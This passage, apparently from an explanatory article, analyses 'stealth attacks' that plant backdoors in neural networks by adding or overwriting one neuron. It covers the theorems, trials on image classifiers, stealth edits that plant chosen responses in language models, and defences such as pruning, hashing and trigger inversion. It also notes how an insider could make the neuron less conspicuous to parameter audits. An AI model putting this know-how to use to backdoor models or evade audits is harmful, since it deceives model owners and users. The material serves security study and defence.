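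High dimension lets the attacker use a neuron with a gentler slope. With n = 100 and M = 10,000, they can lower γ to 0.6 and still have a failure chance of at most about 1 in 8,000. The slope needed to add 5 to the output for a trigger of length 1 then falls from 100 to 25.

Theorem 2 also covers only an added neuron. Overwriting an existing neuron removes its contribution, which could change the outputs on the validation set. In his lecture slides *When AI goes Awry*, Higham lists a theorem for adding a neuron but only an algorithm and experiments for overwriting one. To suggest why overwriting might work, he cites a result on two-layer ReLU networks with at least 100 neurons per layer. In these networks, 99 percent of the weights and biases can be set to zero with an error of at most 15/√d times the sum of the original weights' absolute values, where d is the number of neurons per layer.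 This supports the idea that networks contain a lot of redundancy, but the bound is far too loose to show that a particular neuron can be removed without affecting the owner's tests.

### The two attacks compared

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker must control. An attacker using adversarial examples must control the inputs while the system is in use. They may know the network's parameters, or may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. In the second case, as *Can We Rely on AI?* explains, they can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and recording how the output changes.

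A stealth attacker needs what NIST calls model control. The nearest category in NIST's taxonomy is model poisoning, which NIST places in the training stage, but a stealth attacker can act after training. Someone must later present the trigger to the altered system.

| | Adversarial example | Stealth attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | One input, slightly | One neuron, whose weights may be large |
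| Access needed | Control of the input, plus knowledge of the network or the ability to query it | The ability to edit the code or parameters, and a way to present the trigger |
| Who chooses the output | The attacker, in a targeted attack; Theorem 1 gives only some different label | The attacker |
| What is random in the theorem | The input, drawn from the data | The trigger's feature vector, drawn by the attacker |
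| Role of dimension | Puts most points of a spread-out class near the edge of its region | Makes it unlikely that a validation point spoils the trigger |
| What the owner could notice | Slight changes to the input; the system itself is intact | Nothing on the validation set if the attack succeeds; an altered file or an unusual neuron on inspection |

In high dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. This makes random noise a poor way to find adversarial examples, so an attacker who changes the input has to look for the right direction. The same geometry keeps a randomly directed attack neuron from responding to the owner's tests, which lets an attacker who changes the system pick a direction at random and write the neuron down from a formula.

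*Can We Rely on AI?* notes that the same adversarial change to an input can fool a network on many images, and can even fool other networks. A stealth attack affects only the altered system and its copies, so its reach depends on how many people use that version.

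## Trials on trained networks, and defences

Tyukin and colleagues reported the first trials of the stealth attack on trained networks in their 2021 sequel, which the *IMA Journal of Applied Mathematics* published in October 2023. To meet the reachability condition in practice, they had to find real images with suitable features.

### How closely the trigger must match

In the sequel's targeted attack, the attacker picks a target image, such as a photograph of a particular dog, and draws a random point at a fixed distance δ from its feature vector. A gradient search then adjusts the image's pixels until its features are close to that point, and the adjusted image becomes the trigger. The distance δ is measured in units of R, a radius large enough to cover the owner's validation data, and the search error α is measured as a fraction of δ.

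If the search has no error, a single validation image spoils the attack with a probability of at most about

(1 − s²)^((n−1)/2) / (s√(2πn)), where s = γδ.

With M validation images, the chance of failure is at most M times this figure, so the guaranteed chance of success is no longer capped at 1 − M/2^n, as it was in the 2020 paper.

An error in the search tilts the attack neuron away from its random direction by an angle of up to arcsin α, so more validation images can activate it. With 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation images, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the theorem guarantees a chance of success of at least 0.956 when α is 0.01 and 0.105 when α is 0.05, but gives no guarantee when α is 0.1.

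A further theorem in the sequel allows much larger errors. For the same settings, it guarantees success with probability 0.886 at α = 0.1, and with probability 0.565 if the attacker can vary the features in only five directions. But it assumes that the owner's validation images are random and that their features spread through all 200 dimensions, with a limit on how densely they cluster. Theorem 1 needs a similar assumption, and real features may not satisfy either assumption.

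### Photographs and handwritten digits

Tyukin and colleagues trained a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 87.56 percent accuracy on the test images, while the best networks of this type had reached 99.37 percent. The attack neuron received 128 features from near the end of the network, but only about nine of them were non-zero for a typical image. The owner's validation set held 1,000 images drawn from the training data.

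Tyukin, Higham and Gorban made 20 attacks, each with one added ReLU neuron. Thirteen of the neurons output exactly zero on all 1,000 validation images, and the other seven responded to at least one. This test is strict, because a neuron can respond slightly without changing the network's classification.

The MNIST network was smaller still, with 200 features, of which between 109 and 128 were active for the target images. The owner checked it with 2,475 images. Tyukin and colleagues also tried overwriting an existing neuron in this network, choosing the one with the smallest output weights. They then repeated the attacks, restricting the search to roughly a third as many dimensions.

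| Network | Dimensions used | Distance δ | Successes, added neuron | Successes, replaced neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 9 | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | Reported as feasible, no count |
| MNIST | 109 to 128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced | 32 to 39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| MNIST, reduced | 30 to 39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The triggers for the photographs looked almost the same as their targets, but the digit triggers were visibly different from the original digits. Tyukin and colleagues tested the network on 20 digit triggers before any attack, and it gave 14 of them the same label as their target image. These 14 were therefore not adversarial examples, because only the altered network misclassified them.

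### What the trials show about dimension

Reducing the number of dimensions halved the success rate on digits, even though the search became more accurate. The search error was at most 0.12 in the reduced space at δ = 1/3, compared with 0.18 to 0.44 in the full space, so the lower dimension must have caused the extra failures. Doubling the distance between trigger and target then restored the earlier success rate.

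The formula above predicts this trade-off. For 35 dimensions, 2,475 validation images and an exact match, it gives no guarantee at δ = 1/3, but at δ = 2/3 the attack's chance of failure is at most about 14 percent. A network with few dimensions is therefore harder to attack with a trigger that resembles its target, but an attacker can still succeed with a less similar one.

The attacks worked where the theorems guarantee nothing, so the trials do not confirm the theorems' probabilities. In the first digit trial, the bound on the chance that one validation image spoils the attack was 0.156, so seven images made the guarantee worthless. A perfect match would have lowered the bound to about 0.0005, which is still too high for 2,475 images. Yet all 20 attacks in that series succeeded. The theorem has to hold for the least favourable validation set, and the real set was evidently much easier to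 avoid.

With only twenty attacks, the thirteen successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41 to 85 percent. The networks were small, and a larger validation set would have caught more of the attacks. Tyukin and colleagues treated pixel values as real numbers, whereas image files usually store whole numbers, and they did not check whether rounding would stop a trigger from working.

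Their results on overwriting a neuron are more extensive. In the photograph network, they could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons without changing the network's performance on the validation set. For digits, they trained 100 networks at each of five layer widths. Removing the neuron with the smallest output weights left every validation output unchanged in over 90 percent of networks with 400 neurons in the layer, and in over 60 percent of those with ten. These results are better evidence that an attacker can often find a spare neuron than the general bound in Higham's slides, although the sequel gives no conditions under which one must exist.

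### One response in a language model

*Stealth edits to large language models* extended the idea from images to text in 2024. The study found that the same kind of small edit can correct a model's wrong answer to one prompt or plant a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. The group tested GPT-J, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Mamba with 1.4 billion.

In the largest trial, the researchers put 10,000 corrections into each model at once, and at least 99.8 percent of them worked. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.08 percent on other factual prompts and zero on a sample of Wikipedia text. In the attack trials, which planted one response at a time, even close variants of the trigger prompt seldom set off the response.

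Tyukin, Higham and Gorban explain this selectivity by the intrinsic dimension of the model's features. To measure it, they drew pairs of feature vectors x and y and counted how often a particular kind of flat boundary failed to separate them. If P is the probability that (x − y)·y is at least a chosen threshold, the intrinsic dimension is −1 − log₂P. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and a threshold of zero, this formula gives exactly d.

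In one layer of GPT-J, the features used for the corrections had an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, although each vector has thousands of entries, so about one pair in 213,000 could not be separated. The chance that a random prompt sets off a given edit is then at most 2^(−(1 + 16.7)/2), or about 0.22 percent. GRACE, an earlier editing method, uses features whose intrinsic dimension in the same layer was 13.9, so its limit is about 0.57 percent. In practice the two methods had similar false-alarm rates, so intrinsic dimension gives only an upper limit on the rate. It did predict that edits would work badly in the early layers of Mamba, where intrinsic dimension was low and edits interfered with one another more often.

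This result replaces the length of the feature vector with a quantity the model's owner can measure. But the study also concludes that models that are easy to repair this way are equally easy to attack.

The edits barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-J's score on a small science test fell from 48.90 to 48.44 percent after a single edit, and switching off the overwritten neuron without adding the edit caused the same fall. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the score stayed at about 12.6 percent, but this is weak evidence that the edit did no harm, since many of the questions have ten options and guessing alone would score around 10 percent. All three models are also far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026. The theory does not depend on a model's size, but its bound depends on an intrinsic dimension that would need to be measured again for each new model.

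### Four proposed defences against an insider

Tyukin and colleagues ended the sequel with four proposals for protecting a network, but tested none of them. The insider described in the 2020 paper is hard to stop because they may be the person who installs the defence.

One proposed defence is to replace wide layers, just before the model is released, with deeper, narrower ones that compute the same function. This lowers the dimension available to the attacker. But 13 of 20 attacks succeeded on the photograph network with about nine active features, and the success rate of the digit attacks recovered once the triggers could lie further from their targets. Narrow layers make overwriting a neuron riskier for the attacker, since removing one tends to do more damage. They do not stop an insider from adding a neuron, or from making the edit after the conversion.

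Pruning, the removal of redundant neurons, takes away the neurons an attacker could overwrite. The insider can again add one instead, although an owner who knows how many neurons each layer should have could notice the extra one. Pruning after an attack may not remove the planted neuron, because the sequel's procedure removes neurons with small output weights and the attack neuron's output weight has to be large enough to change the answer.

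An owner would do better to remove neurons that are inactive on clean data. A successful ReLU attack neuron outputs zero on every validation image, so it would be among the first removed, and removing it would not change any validation output. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) evaluated 17 defences, including one that works on this principle. They found that defences that examine a model's parameters could mitigate established backdoors, but they designed a new backdoor that resisted these defences. Their results do not establish how well such pruning works against a stealth attack, particularly one that uses a sigmoid neuron, whose output is never exactly zero.

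Tyukin and colleagues also suggest making triggers harder to find by hiding or randomising the gradients that guide the search. They acknowledge that this may not always stop an attacker. It is especially weak against an insider, who can copy the network, switch off the protection in the copy and search there.

The last proposal is hashing. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a one-bit change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code. The owner records the hash of a trusted model and compares it with the hash of the running model. This is the most reliable of the four defences against changes made after the hash was recorded, since it can detect a change however well the altered network behaves. But if an insider edits the model before the hash is recorded, the hash will match the tampered version. A digital signature has the same weakness, because it ties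 the file to whoever approved it but does not show that the file was clean when they approved it.

Somebody other than the insider has to record the model as it leaves training and account for every later difference. This catches the insider only if they did not interfere with training itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe other controls, such as limiting each employee's access and regularly replacing the running system with a fresh copy. Replacement removes edits made to the running system, but not edits in the master file.

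Most of the insider cases they cite involve theft of code or trade secrets. The closest to the 2020 scenario is a report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. Few details are public, and the report describes sabotage rather than a hidden trigger.

### Finding a backdoor without the original

An owner who has no trusted earlier copy must look for signs of tampering in the model itself. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied this problem (final report by Reese and colleagues). Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and contractors competed to detect those.

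Two detection methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the owner has similar clean models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computation and was arguably the more successful method in the competition.

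Stealth attacks pose a problem for trigger inversion. Many inversion methods look for a pattern that pushes a wide range of images into one category, but a stealth attack may be triggered only by one image and its near-copies. An inactive ReLU neuron also has zero gradient, so a search that follows the gradient from clean images won't detect the neuron unless it happens to reach an input that activates it.

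Reese and colleagues conclude that there is still no known way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. They call large language models a "security crisis", because there are so many possible text triggers that the older detection methods are computationally infeasible. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it is in use.

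A stealth attack may still be detectable from the network's parameters. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks left in images, features and parameters. No single attack left the smallest trace in all three. Attacks with less visible triggers tended to leave somewhat larger traces in the parameters.

The ten attacks included DFBA, which is related to the stealth attack, but not the stealth attack itself. DFBA plants a backdoor by editing weights without retraining, and uses a single channel (a group of units that share the same weights) in each layer. It left by far the largest trace on two measures of the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the upper limit on how strongly any channel can amplify its input was 17.8 for DFBA, compared with 6.1 for a clean network and at most 10.7 for the other attacks. DFBA's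 trigger changed the activity of one channel by 413, while no other attack produced a change above 14.3.

An auditor can compute the first measure from the weights alone, but would need to know the trigger to use the second. A third measure averages over all the channels in a late layer. DFBA scored lower on it than several ordinary backdoors because the average hid the one unusual channel.

The digit attacks in the sequel would probably stand out on a measure like the first. To raise the output by 50 with γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the attack neuron needs a slope of about 3,000, with features measured in units of R. Tajalli and colleagues designed their measure for convolutional channels, so an auditor would have to adapt it to the fully connected layers that contain the sequel's attack neurons. An attacker could make the neuron less conspicuous by aiming for a smaller change in the output, or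 by using a lower γ if the dimension is high enough.
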